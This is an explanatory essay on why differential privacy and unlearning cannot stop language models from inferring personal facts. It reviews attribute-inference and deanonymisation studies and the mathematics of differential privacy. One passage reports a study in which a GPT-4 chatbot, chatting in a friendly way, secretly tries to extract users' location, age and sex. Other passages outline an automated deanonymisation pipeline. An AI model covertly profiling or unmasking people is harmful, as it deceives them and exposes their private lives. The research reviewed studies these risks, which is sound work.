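# Why differential privacy and unlearning cannot stop inference from general knowledge

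## Memorised facts and inferred facts

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reveal a private fact about a person in two ways. It may have memorised the fact from a document in its training data, or it may infer the fact from clues and general knowledge. Differential privacy and machine unlearning, two of the main technical protections for personal data in machine learning, address the first case. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a model's output, and machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on that record. Neither prevents the model from inferring the fact without the record.

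Suppose a developer's crawler copies a web page with a woman's name and home address into a training set. If somebody later types her name into the trained model and it completes the line with her address, the model has memorised that fact. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) gives an example of an inferred fact. Under a forum post about commuting, a pseudonymous user complains of a nasty intersection and of always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, which Melbourne is well known for, a driver turning right pulls over to the left and waits for the lights to change. OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred from the comment alone that the user was in Melbourne.

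The woman's address is a memorised fact because it reached the model through her own record. The commuter's city is an inferred fact. The model worked it out from a comment that never mentions the city, and it needed no earlier text by or about the commuter.

### What a model holds

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It produces an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which number in the billions in current models. Developers train the model on a huge body of text, the training data, by adjusting the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Most of this text comes from web pages and books. Later stages of training add sample prompts, some taken from earlier users' requests,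 with good responses to them, as well as human ratings of the model's answers.

A model has memorised a passage when its weights encode it closely enough for the model to reproduce it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes the early demonstration that GPT-2, from 2019, could reproduce personal contact details word for word. Memorisation remains a concern with newer models. The test suite *aiXamine* (2026) includes requests for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of messages from the bankrupt energy company. On a scale where 100 means the model revealed none, GPT-4o scored 99.5 and the later GPT-5 scored 11.5.

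But producing a string does not prove that the model stored it. Ask for 2 to the power of 100, and the right answer may come from a page that contained it or from an ability to multiply. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this example to divide what a model retains into information about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, and information about the process that produced the data, which they call generalisation. They write unintended memorisation as

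H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

where H stands for uncertainty, X for the data, Θ for the true pattern behind the data and Θ̂ for the trained model. The first term is the uncertainty about the data that remains for someone who already knows the pattern. The second is what remains once that person also has the model. If the pattern alone suffices to reconstruct a passage, the difference is zero, however fluently the model recites it. General knowledge, in the sense that matters for privacy, belongs on the side of the pattern: regularities about places, populations, language and causes that hold whether or not any one person's data went into training.

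Attribute inference means predicting a trait of a person, called an attribute, from other information about them. Staab and colleagues studied eight attributes, including age, income, place of birth and relationship status. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) counts a conclusion as inference only if the writer did not state it, so copying "Melbourne" out of a comment that contains the word is extraction.

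Probability theory gives this kind of reasoning an exact form. An observer begins with a prior, the probability they give to a claim before seeing the evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(Melbourne | hook turn) = P(hook turn | Melbourne) × P(Melbourne) / P(hook turn)

In an invented example, 10,000 of a million commuters who post online live in Melbourne, so the prior probability that any one of them lives there is 1%. One in 100 of the Melbourne commuters mentions a hook turn at some point, compared with one in 100,000 of the others. About 100 of the people who mention it therefore live in Melbourne, and about 10 live elsewhere. The posterior probability that someone who mentions a hook turn lives in Melbourne is 100 out of 110, or roughly 91%.

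Every number in this calculation describes a population. The commuter contributes only the comment, which the model receives after training. Deleting one commuter's data from the training set would not change the result.

### The counterfactual test

A direct way to tell memorised facts from inferred ones is to remove the person's record from the training data, retrain the model and ask the same question. The original model had memorised the fact if the retrained model can no longer answer, and inferred it if the retrained model still can. *SoK*, a survey of memorisation (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), states this test for attributes. A correct prediction may only mean that the model has learned how traits go together in the population, so the evidence for memorisation is that a model trained without the record gets the prediction wrong.

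Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turn the idea into a score for a document x:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

The scores use averages because chance affects every training run. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and measured performance as the share of next tokens predicted correctly. An old press announcement typed entirely in capitals had a memorisation score of 0.65. One of many near-identical notices about stock options scored 0.04, because models trained without it could still predict it from the similar notices in their training data.

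In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models, with up to eight billion parameters, on the same corpus, but added invented biographies to the training data of one model in each pair, some repeated up to 256 times. Each biography gave a name, nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and random identifier. After 16 repetitions, an eight-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail almost every time if the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. The models trained without the biographies could still name a person's nationality from the name alone more often than chance, although a random identifier can't be inferred this way. A single biography therefore contains some facts that a model can learn only from that record and others that it can partly infer without it.

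Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation weakens when the sensitive text is surrounded by a larger corpus or placed early in training. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. Neither step should weaken the model's guess from the name, and a larger corpus may well make that guess more accurate. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, and found that once the data exceed this capacity, the models begin to retain fewer details of particular samples and learn more reusable patterns.

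Retraining a commercial model to check whether it memorised one person's record would cost far too much. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a check that needs only the existing model. The check divides the probability of a passage's ending after its own beginning by the average probability of the same ending after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. "John Doe" may be a likely ending to "The murder was committed by", but it is a stock name that appears in many other places, so a high probability is weak evidence that the model memorised the passage. In the largest models of two openly available families, OPT and LLaMA, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual method counts as memorised were common text of this sort. In a trial with 50 passages, the ratio correlated reasonably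 well (0.71) with the retraining score.

The shortcut filters out only common endings, though, and an ending can be uncommon but still deducible. "Melbourne" is an unusual ending in general but a likely one after a remark about hook turns, which makes it 91 times likelier by the invented numbers above. Any model with some knowledge of Australian traffic could complete a passage that goes from hook turns to Melbourne. If that passage were in the training data, the ratio would still mark it as memorised, and only retraining would classify it correctly.

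### Why real cases mix the two

The counterfactual test measures a difference in performance, which can be of any size and depends on what counts as the person's record. For a famous person, the result depends almost entirely on this choice. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) covers 995 of the people with the most-viewed pages on English Wikipedia, and treats their occupation, country of residence, age bracket and gender as facts that an informed model could supply whatever text it is given. If one of them complained about hook turns under their own name, the model might answer "Melbourne" without using the clue. Removing one article about them would not change the answer, because thousands of others repeat the same fact. Each article would therefore score close to zero on the measure of Zhang and colleagues, although the model has memorised the fact in the everyday sense.

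Removing everything about the person is also difficult when facts about them can be inferred from other people's records. Hartmann and colleagues imagine training data that state in one place that A is a student of B, and in another that B is a professor at university X. A capable model can infer where A studies, although no document states this. The first statement may well be on B's page, so it is unclear whose record would have to be removed.

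When a person is lightly documented, a model has only a few traces of them and infers the rest from what is typical of similar people. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models often cluster rarely mentioned people together, which limits the recall of details unique to one of them. Models can still sometimes infer details that follow a convention. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested models with public training data so that they could check who was in it. They prompted the models, in 32 languages, for named people's email addresses and phone numbers. The models rarely succeeded. Most of the correct email addresses were Gmail addresses built from the person's name, and with such strong cues the models could also produce correct addresses for people outside the training data. They almost never produced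 correct phone numbers, which do not follow from a name. In the few exceptions, all in Russian, the prompt included an email address that contained the phone number's digits.

A model could also infer many of the Enron addresses, because they consist of a first name, a dot, a surname and the company's domain. A low Enron score therefore shows that a model will produce the addresses, but not whether it memorised or inferred them.

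Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the privacy risk. This is well supported as a finding about memorisation in the models they tested, none larger than 13 billion parameters. It is less convincing as a finding about privacy, because a message can reach someone whether the model memorised their address or inferred it correctly.

A model can learn about a person absent from its training data only by inference, but that can be enough to reveal facts about them. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares language models with a standard statistical method that estimates a person's ethnicity from surname and place of residence. The statistical method does much worse on surnames missing from the US Census list, because it has no figures for them. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash classified those surnames as accurately as the others.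 Some of them may still appear in the training data, but they are the ones a model is least likely to have memorised. Inference also applies to the hook-turn commuter and to anyone whose words someone else pastes into a model.

### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act on the training data, the trained model, its input text, its output, or how people use that output. These safeguards protect the woman and the commuter to very different degrees.

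Before training, the developer can delete the page with the woman's address. Protecting the commuter this way would mean deleting what people have written about hook turns, and the model could then no longer tell a visitor how to turn right in central Melbourne. Changing the weights after training has the same problem, because the developer can target the woman's address but the model has no entry for the commuter.

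Editing the text that the model reads is more promising for the commuter, who could have written "waiting to turn" instead. Staab and colleagues found that the anonymisation tools of 2023 left many such clues in place. Rewriting a prompt does little to protect the woman, because an inquirer only has to type her name. A model can decline to answer in both cases, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that such an output filter leaves the memorised information in the weights, where someone with direct access to them may still extract it. Rules can also limit how the information is used. A law that forbids a landlord to act on an applicant's inferred religion applies regardless of how the landlord's software reached its conclusion.

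A model with web access can read the woman's page even if the page was never in its training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, therefore distinguish a model's role as a data store from its roles as an inference engine and a search engine. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) similarly distinguishes facts that an automated profiler searches for, infers from context, or combines from many sources. Research has concentrated on the data store. Of 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, Mireshghallah and Li assign 48.4% to training data leakage and 5.8% to attribute inference.

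The woman can ask for a clear promise that the model will behave much as it would have if her page had never been in the training data. That promise already holds for the commuter, so it gives no added protection. A stronger promise, that nobody will learn anything new about a person with the model's help, would cover the commuter but conflict with the model's usefulness, since anyone who learns from the model what a hook turn is can work out the commuter's city without further help from it. Which promise about inferred facts can a developer or lawmaker state without contradiction, and keep?

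## How accurately language models infer personal facts

A model that places one commuter in Melbourne may have been lucky. How much protection people need against inference depends on how often such guesses are right, and for whom. Since 2023, researchers have measured this using real forum posts, posts by invented people, and names alone. When a person's posts contain usable clues, strong models usually reach the same conclusion as a careful human reader, and they can sometimes identify the writer. They do much worse when given only a name.

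### From clues to ranked guesses

Someone can profile a writer by sending a model the writer's posts and a list of traits to infer. Staab and colleagues asked for all eight attributes in their study at once. For each attribute it could infer, the model returned up to three guesses in order of likelihood, with its reasons. Older author-profiling programs had to learn each trait from a large set of labelled texts, whereas a general-purpose model has already learned which clues go with which traits.

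Staab and colleagues wrote example comments to resemble real ones. In one, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing and calls it their only specific memory from first grade. American children start first grade at about six, so the writer was born around 1963. In another, a student in Switzerland mentions an obligatory "RS" before university. RS is the Swiss army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male.

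Language models can infer personal facts from structured records as well as from prose. In a side experiment, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the census records of 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York, each reduced to a few entries such as area, income and citizenship status, and asked for a missing entry. GPT-4 inferred place of birth, income and gender almost as accurately as programs trained on about 100,000 such records. It could hardly have recognised individuals from so few entries, so it must have relied on patterns in the population.

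The two usual scores are top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess, and top-3 accuracy, which counts a correct answer anywhere in the first three. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a person lives in Qatar and the model guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order. The answer fails on top-1 accuracy but passes on top-3. A short list may be nearly as useful as a single answer to someone who can check each guess.

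### The first measurement on real posts

Staab and colleagues tested how accurately nine models inferred personal facts from 520 public Reddit profiles, which contained 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guess was most accurate for sex (97.8%) and least accurate for income (62.5%). An age counted as right if it was within five years of the labeled age. GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds per profile, while a human reader took a few minutes. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model made profiling 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster, partly because one person can run many requests at once.

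The researchers labeled the Reddit profiles by reading them and inferring what they could, without checking the answers with the users. They rated their certainty in each label from 1 to 5, and the test used the 1,066 labels rated at least 3. They could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. The 85.5% is therefore the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with fairly confident human readers. If the same stereotype leads a researcher and GPT-4 to the same wrong answer, that answer still counts as correct.

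A second reader checked about a quarter of the labels. Both readers were fairly certain about 246 labels and agreed on 222 of them. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222. Some of its apparent errors were probably due to doubtful labels, though this check would miss any mistake that both readers made.

The selection of cases matters at least as much. The 520 people have 4,160 traits between them, eight each, but the score covers only the quarter or so that the readers were certain enough of. The comments also came from 381 forums that the researchers had picked because people there tend to reveal personal details. The score therefore overstates the risk to someone who posts only about chess openings.

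Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to 66% for the largest (70 billion). Larger models have more general knowledge but can also memorise more, so either could explain this trend. GPT-4's results by difficulty point to general knowledge. Accuracy mostly fell as the readers' difficulty ratings for the labels rose, but GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3. Level 3 cases took more reasoning, while level 4 cases often depended on an obscure fact, such as the name of a local drink, that a human had to look up but GPT-4 had already learned.

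The comments had been public for years, so the models might have trained on them. To check, Staab and colleagues gave the models the beginnings of 720 of the longer comments and compared the continuations with the real endings. The close matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other items that appear in many places online. They couldn't run the check on Anthropic's Claude models because they had limited access to them. For the other models, the result makes word-for-word memorisation an unlikely explanation. A model could still have retained the gist of a user's history without the wording, and only the counterfactual test of retraining it without the comments would show whether it had.

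### Invented people

Testing models on fictional people avoids this problem. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to draft 300 personal profiles and had language models write comments as these characters in simulated Reddit threads. The dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments. Forty people shown a mix of these and real Reddit comments told them apart 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

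The models tested cannot have memorised facts about the characters, so every correct answer came from inference or luck. GPT-4 again did best of the 18 models, with 76%. The table compares GPT-4's top-1 accuracy, in percent, on the two datasets.

| Attribute | Real Reddit users (Staab and colleagues) | Invented users (Yukhymenko and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 |
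| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 |

Yukhymenko and colleagues explain the overall drop of about ten points by noting that real people sometimes state their age or city outright, which the instructions to the characters ruled out. This explanation is plainer than reading the drop as the part of the Reddit score that came from memory. Memory would also not explain why scores for three attributes went up.

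SynthPAI has its own biases. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, including a description of how each character writes, so the comments may contain exactly the associations that GPT-4 has learned. The dataset also keeps a label only if a human reader's conclusion matched the profile. *Beyond PII* (2025) therefore describes it as texts paired with attributes that language models can reliably infer. Before this filtering, the human labels agreed with the profiles 83% of the time. If readers of real posts err about as often, a fair number of the Reddit labels are wrong.

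A chatbot can also draw out clues that a person would not have posted. Staab and colleagues simulated this with 20 invented users, played by GPT-4 under instructions not to reveal their details. Another copy of GPT-4 chatted with them in a friendly way while secretly trying to find out where they lived and their age and sex. Over 224 conversations, its first guesses were right 59.2% of the time.

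### Newer models and better labels

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) ran the direct method of Staab and colleagues on SynthPAI with OpenAI's GPT-4o and reported 88.7% accuracy. This is 12 points above GPT-4's score, but the two aren't directly comparable because Khan, He and colleagues used a filtered set of 700 labels and accepted broader answers, such as the right country when the label names a city.

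Khan and colleagues' second dataset is more informative because its labels do not depend on a reader's guess. It holds 93,591 real comments by 208 Reddit users who had displayed their own age or sex next to their usernames. The researchers discarded comments that stated either trait outright, and direct prompting still reached 92.1%. However, the test covers only two attributes, and random guessing would get sex right half the time.

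Khan and colleagues also built a profiler that records which posts support each guess. On the real comments, it typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. They took cases the profiler had got right, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right in 73.3% of them, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. On SynthPAI the figures were 66.4% and 80.9%. In one case, the profiler had inferred a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and student life. Without those posts, it guessed a medium income.

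This experiment changes the input but not the training data, so it complements the counterfactual test. A model that had memorised facts about a user would depend little on particular posts. Most guesses survived the deletion, but long histories repeat the same clues in other posts, and a guess about sex will often be right without any clue.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and few measurements of newer models exist. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored what GPT-5.2 Thinking, a later OpenAI model, inferred about people from their conversations. The paper gave high scores to 90% of the inferences about the languages a person uses, 67% of those about current residence and 45% of those about family composition. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, but they show a similar spread between attributes. In the tests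 on SynthPAI, newer and larger models within a family did better than their predecessors, so the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o probably understate what current models can do.

Photographs also contain clues, such as a road marking or the shape of a plug socket. SynthPAI contains only text, and Yukhymenko and colleagues name images as a domain for future work.

### From traits to identities

A few traits can single a person out. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of the US population. Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous text or account to a real identity or to another account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this from start to finish in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

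Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, which let the researchers check the answers. A language model removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each user's posts, and an AI agent with web search then tried to identify the person from the edited summary. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and in nearly all other cases it gave no name. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%, and its recall, the share of all targets that it found, was 67%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

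People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They also tested the agent on people who had reason to expect some anonymity, using partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, the agent identified 9, was wrong about 2, and refused or abstained for the other 22. The researchers judged the matches by hand because no answer key exists, and they note that nobody can fully verify them.

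An agent on the open web makes it hard to tell how much the model contributes and how much the search engine does. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that works on fixed collections of profiles, in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model summarises the identifying details in each person's posts.
2. **Search.** A program turns the summaries into lists of numbers and picks out the most similar candidates.
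3. **Reason.** A model compares the leading candidates with the target and chooses one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, so that the system can answer only when it is sure.

The task was to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. At 99% precision, an older method, first used to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings, found 0.1% of the accounts. Similarity search raised this to 4.4%, and the reasoning stage raised it to 45.1%.

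Much of the evidence for deduction comes from that last step. The 45.1% came from GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, which makes the model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. At low effort the figure was 36.0%. In a harder task, Lermen and colleagues split people's Reddit activity by film forum and matched the halves using only the films discussed. Higher effort raised recall from 5.2% to 8.5% at 90% precision, and from 1.4% to 2.8% at 99%. Extra steps help a model that deduces the match because it can check one clue against another, but they would add little if the model had memorised whose account it was.

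Recall also grew with the number of clues. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Bayes' rule predicts this kind of growth, because each shared film that few others discuss makes a match more probable.

Memorisation could still have contributed to these results. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training datasets include Hacker News and Reddit, but not LinkedIn. A model could use a memorised post as an extra clue, and longer reasoning would give it more chances to do so. In the LinkedIn task, more reasoning effort helped only at the strictest settings. At 90% precision, low effort did as well as high (55.0% against 54.2%). The extra reasoning in that task seems to have mainly helped the model distinguish sure matches from doubtful ones.

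The high precision depends on a favourable assumption, that everyone the system looks for has an account in the collection. In practice many people will have none, and any match for them is false. Lermen and colleagues give the precision as

precision = π × T / (π × T + π × F + (1 − π) × N)

where π is the share of targets who do have an account there, T is the rate at which the system finds the right account for them, F is the rate at which it picks a wrong one for them, and N is the rate at which it names an account for people who have none. Take invented values of 50% for T and 1% each for F and N. If everyone has an account, precision is 98%. If one target in 100 has one, it falls to 33%, and two out of three identifications point to the wrong person.

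An attacker can make up for this by answering only in the clearest cases. Lermen and colleagues estimated the effect by splitting Reddit histories into two parts, with a one-year gap between them. Even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system could keep 90% precision and still find the match for about 9% of the targets that had one.

### What a name alone gives away

In all of these tests, the model had a person's own words. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, gave the model only a name. 303 residents of the European Union entered their full names into an online tool, and each chose a few of 50 personal features to check. The tool had GPT-4o complete short statements about each participant, such as where they live. The participants judged the results, and the top guess was correct 45% of the time.

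GPT-4o reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 features, but some of these were easy to guess and others were tested on few people. Sex (94%), sexual orientation (about 83%), native language and eye colour all have common answers or are linked to a person's name. The model correctly gave the number of people a participant had killed for seven of the eight who asked, and its score for awards received is based on three people. It got none of 47 heights right and about 4% of birth dates.

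A correct birth date is a useful sign of memorisation, because a random guess at a full date has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right. For 100 famous people, both GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave birth dates with a precision of at least 83%, compared with 4% for ordinary participants. This difference suggests that the models have memorised a good deal about famous people and little about most others.

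GPT-4o seems to have inferred most of what it got right about the participants from their names. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. GPT-4o was also slightly less accurate for people with rare names than for people with common names (45.6% against 50.0%). If it had relied mainly on memory, it should have been most accurate for people with rare names, because a rare name points to fewer people.

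However, accuracy was higher for features that participants had seen or put online (60.8%) than for the rest (32.2%). This may be partly because the features people put online are often easier to guess. Among participants who checked their sex, 87% said it was online, compared with 10% of those who checked their weight.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o did more than name the most common answer, since it also did well for less common traits such as blue eyes. The tool's design weakens this argument, because participants had to enter the true answer first and the tool sent the model that answer's first two letters, mixed with 20 random letter pairs. A model that has to complete "bl" after a statement about eye colour will probably write "blue" whoever the person is. The tool corrects for what the model writes about an unnamed person, but the hint may still affect the results.

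As with the Enron addresses, the output alone cannot show whether GPT-4o memorised a fact or inferred it. Staufer and colleagues note that a model may also have simply given an answer that is common in the population. The tool's confidence score does not distinguish these cases either, because it measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, and a consistent answer can be wrong. Several models repeatedly described people as ambidextrous, and GPT-4o was right about the handedness of only one participant in 17.

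## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy guarantees that a published result would have been almost as likely if any one person's record had been different. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases such as censuses and medical studies, and developers now also use it to train language models. The guarantee applies to records, but the models that profiled SynthPAI's invented characters had no records of them to memorise.

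### Epsilon and delta

Suppose a statistics office publishes the exact number of 52-year-old women in its data. In an example from *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022), the count is 523 with Jessie's record and 522 without it. Someone who already knows everyone else's age and sex can subtract 522 from 523 and learn that Jessie is a 52-year-old woman. A differentially private algorithm adds random noise to the count, so the result could be 523, 519 or 530 with or without Jessie's record.

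An algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases x and y that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(y) ∈ S]

Pr is the probability, which comes only from the algorithm's random choices. S can be any outcome, such as a published count above 520. The constant e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number, zero or larger, that sets the strength of the guarantee. One record can make an outcome at most 1.105 times as likely when ε = 0.1, 2.7 times when ε = 1, and about 22,000 times when ε = 10. Because x and y can be swapped, the same factor limits how much less likely an outcome can become. At ε = 0 the output could not depend on the data, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

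Many practical systems meet a looser version, called (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(y) ∈ S] + δ

The added δ (delta) allows outcomes that break the e^ε limit, as long as they are very improbable. δ must be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the database. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes an algorithm that picks one person at random and publishes their record. This algorithm exposes someone every time it runs, yet it satisfies the looser definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

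*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes two further properties that make the definition practical. Composition means that the guarantee weakens predictably over repeated releases; for example, ten releases with ε = 0.1 are together at least as private as one with ε = 1. Post-processing immunity means that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the original data.

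### A study of smokers

In an invented example, researchers count how many of 10,000 smokers have a lung disease and publish the count with ε = 0.1. A standard method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, gives the rule for its spread:

scale of the noise = sensitivity / ε

Sensitivity is the most that one person can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the noise scale is 1/0.1 = 10. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the noise, is about 14 people. In a group of 10,000, noise of this size shifts the disease rate by about 0.14 percentage points.

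Suppose the true count is 1,500 and the published count is 1,509, so the noise was 9. If one participant with the disease had been recorded as healthy, the true count would have been 1,499, and publishing 1,509 would have required noise of 10. Under the Laplace curve, noise of 9 is e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely as noise of 10. No other published number gives a larger ratio, because one record changes the true count by at most 1.

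An insurer that has never connected smoking with the disease gives every customer a 1% chance of having it. After reading the study, it raises its estimate for a customer who smokes to about 15%. She was not in the study, which may have ended before she was born.

If she had taken part, her answer could have changed the probability of any published count by a factor of at most 1.105. By Bayes' rule, the insurer's odds that she has the disease could then differ by at most the same factor from what they would be if the study had listed her as healthy whatever she answered. The insurer's estimate would therefore be between about 13.8% and 16.3%, instead of 15%. Staying out of the study would have spared her at most this small difference and none of the increase from 1% to 15%.

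### What the guarantee compares

Kasiviswanathan and Smith turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. Their observer starts with a prior b, which gives a probability to every possible database and can include any auxiliary information. After seeing an output t, the observer uses Bayes' rule to reach a posterior:

b₀(x | t) = Pr[A(x) = t] × b(x) / Σ Pr[A(z) = t] × b(z)

The sum runs over all possible databases z. Kasiviswanathan and Smith then imagine that the algorithm had replaced person i's record with a fixed default before it ran. They write x₋ᵢ for the database after this replacement. An observer who saw the same output in that world would reach another posterior:

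bᵢ(x | t) = Pr[A(x₋ᵢ) = t] × b(x) / Σ Pr[A(z₋ᵢ) = t] × b(z)

The distance between b₀ and bᵢ is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one claim. The paper's Theorem 2.2 states that if A is ε-differentially private, this distance is at most e^ε − 1 for every prior, output and person.

The proof follows from the definition. Replacing one record changes the probability of the output by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the rest of the database contains. These probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the posteriors also stay close. (The published proof starts from ε/2 to allow for this double use, but a slightly tighter calculation gives the stated bound for ε itself.) For small ε, Kasiviswanathan and Smith also prove that, conversely, any algorithm that keeps the gap small for everyone is differentially private with a somewhat larger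 ε, so the definition requires little beyond keeping this gap small.

The bound is 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and reaches 100 points at ε = 0.69. Above that, the theorem allows any change in belief, although the definition still limits the ratio between probabilities.

The theorem compares two posteriors, held by observers who have both read the release. Both have learned about smoking and lung disease from the other 9,999 participants, so both put the risk for the insurer's customer at about 15%. The comparison does not include the earlier estimate of 1%. The theorem bounds only the part of an observer's change in belief that depends on person i's record, however large the part that comes from general knowledge.

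Kifer and colleagues defend this choice. If the standard compared the prior with the posterior, anything learned from the data would count as a privacy breach, including the fact that smoking causes cancer, and no useful release could meet the standard for every observer. They cite the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed its volunteers until 1972. Because of that study, anyone who sees a Millennial chain-smoking can infer a raised risk of lung cancer, even though the study ended before Millennials were born and so could not have used their records.

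### Records as causes

A published disease rate is strongly correlated with the health of the people in the study, and also with the health of smokers who stayed out of it. Differential privacy does not remove such correlations. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that much confusion about the definition disappears if it is read as a limit on causation:

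Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)]

O is the output and Dᵢ is person i's record. The expression do(Dᵢ = d), from the study of causation, means that someone sets that record to d and leaves the other records unchanged. A drug trial uses the same logic when researchers decide by coin toss who gets the drug. Medical researchers call the ratio of the two probabilities relative risk, so ε caps the relative risk of any output from changing one record.

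Tschantz and colleagues separate the record from the attribute it reports. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's record as well as her own, so limiting the effect of one record does not cap the total effect of her genes on the result. They connect this to McSherry's distinction between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you". Differential privacy protects "secrets from you", meaning the data you handed over. The insurer's customer has a secret about her that the study never received from her, and the Melbourne commuter is in the same position.

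The counterfactual test also involves removing a record, retraining the model and repeating the question. Differential privacy guarantees in advance that removing the record will change the average result little. With ε = 0.1 and whole documents as the protected records, no document could have a memorisation score above about 0.1 on Zhang and colleagues' scale, which runs up to 1. An inferred fact scores close to zero with or without differential privacy.

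### Why shared patterns survive the noise

The amount of noise in the smoking study depends on the sensitivity and ε, not on the number of people. If noise changes the count by 14 people, the disease rate shifts by 14 percentage points in a study of 100 smokers, by 0.14 points in a study of 10,000 and by 0.0014 points in a study of a million. One participant contributes at most 1 to the count, which is smaller than the typical noise in all three studies. A private algorithm can therefore learn what many records have in common but learns little about what sets one record apart.

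Cormode showed that this is enough to predict personal traits. He used a simple program called a naive Bayes classifier, which takes what an observer knows about a person, t₁ to tₘ, and chooses the value s of the unknown trait with the highest score:

score(s) = Pr(s) × Pr(t₁ | s) × … × Pr(tₘ | s)

To predict occupation, for example, the program uses counts to estimate how common each occupation is and how often people in it are women or work long hours. In Cormode's version, each person affects at most m counts, so the scale of the noise is m/ε. With a few traits and ε between 0.1 and 1, the noise added to each count has one or two digits.

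His main dataset covered 30,718 adults from a survey similar to a census. Always naming the most common of the 14 occupations would have been right 13% of the time. The private classifier did better than that, and its accuracy fell only gradually as he lowered ε. Even at ε = 0.01 it kept some predictive power. It predicted marital status with over 80% confidence for more than 8,000 people. In some of his tests, accuracy on such confident predictions reached 85%.

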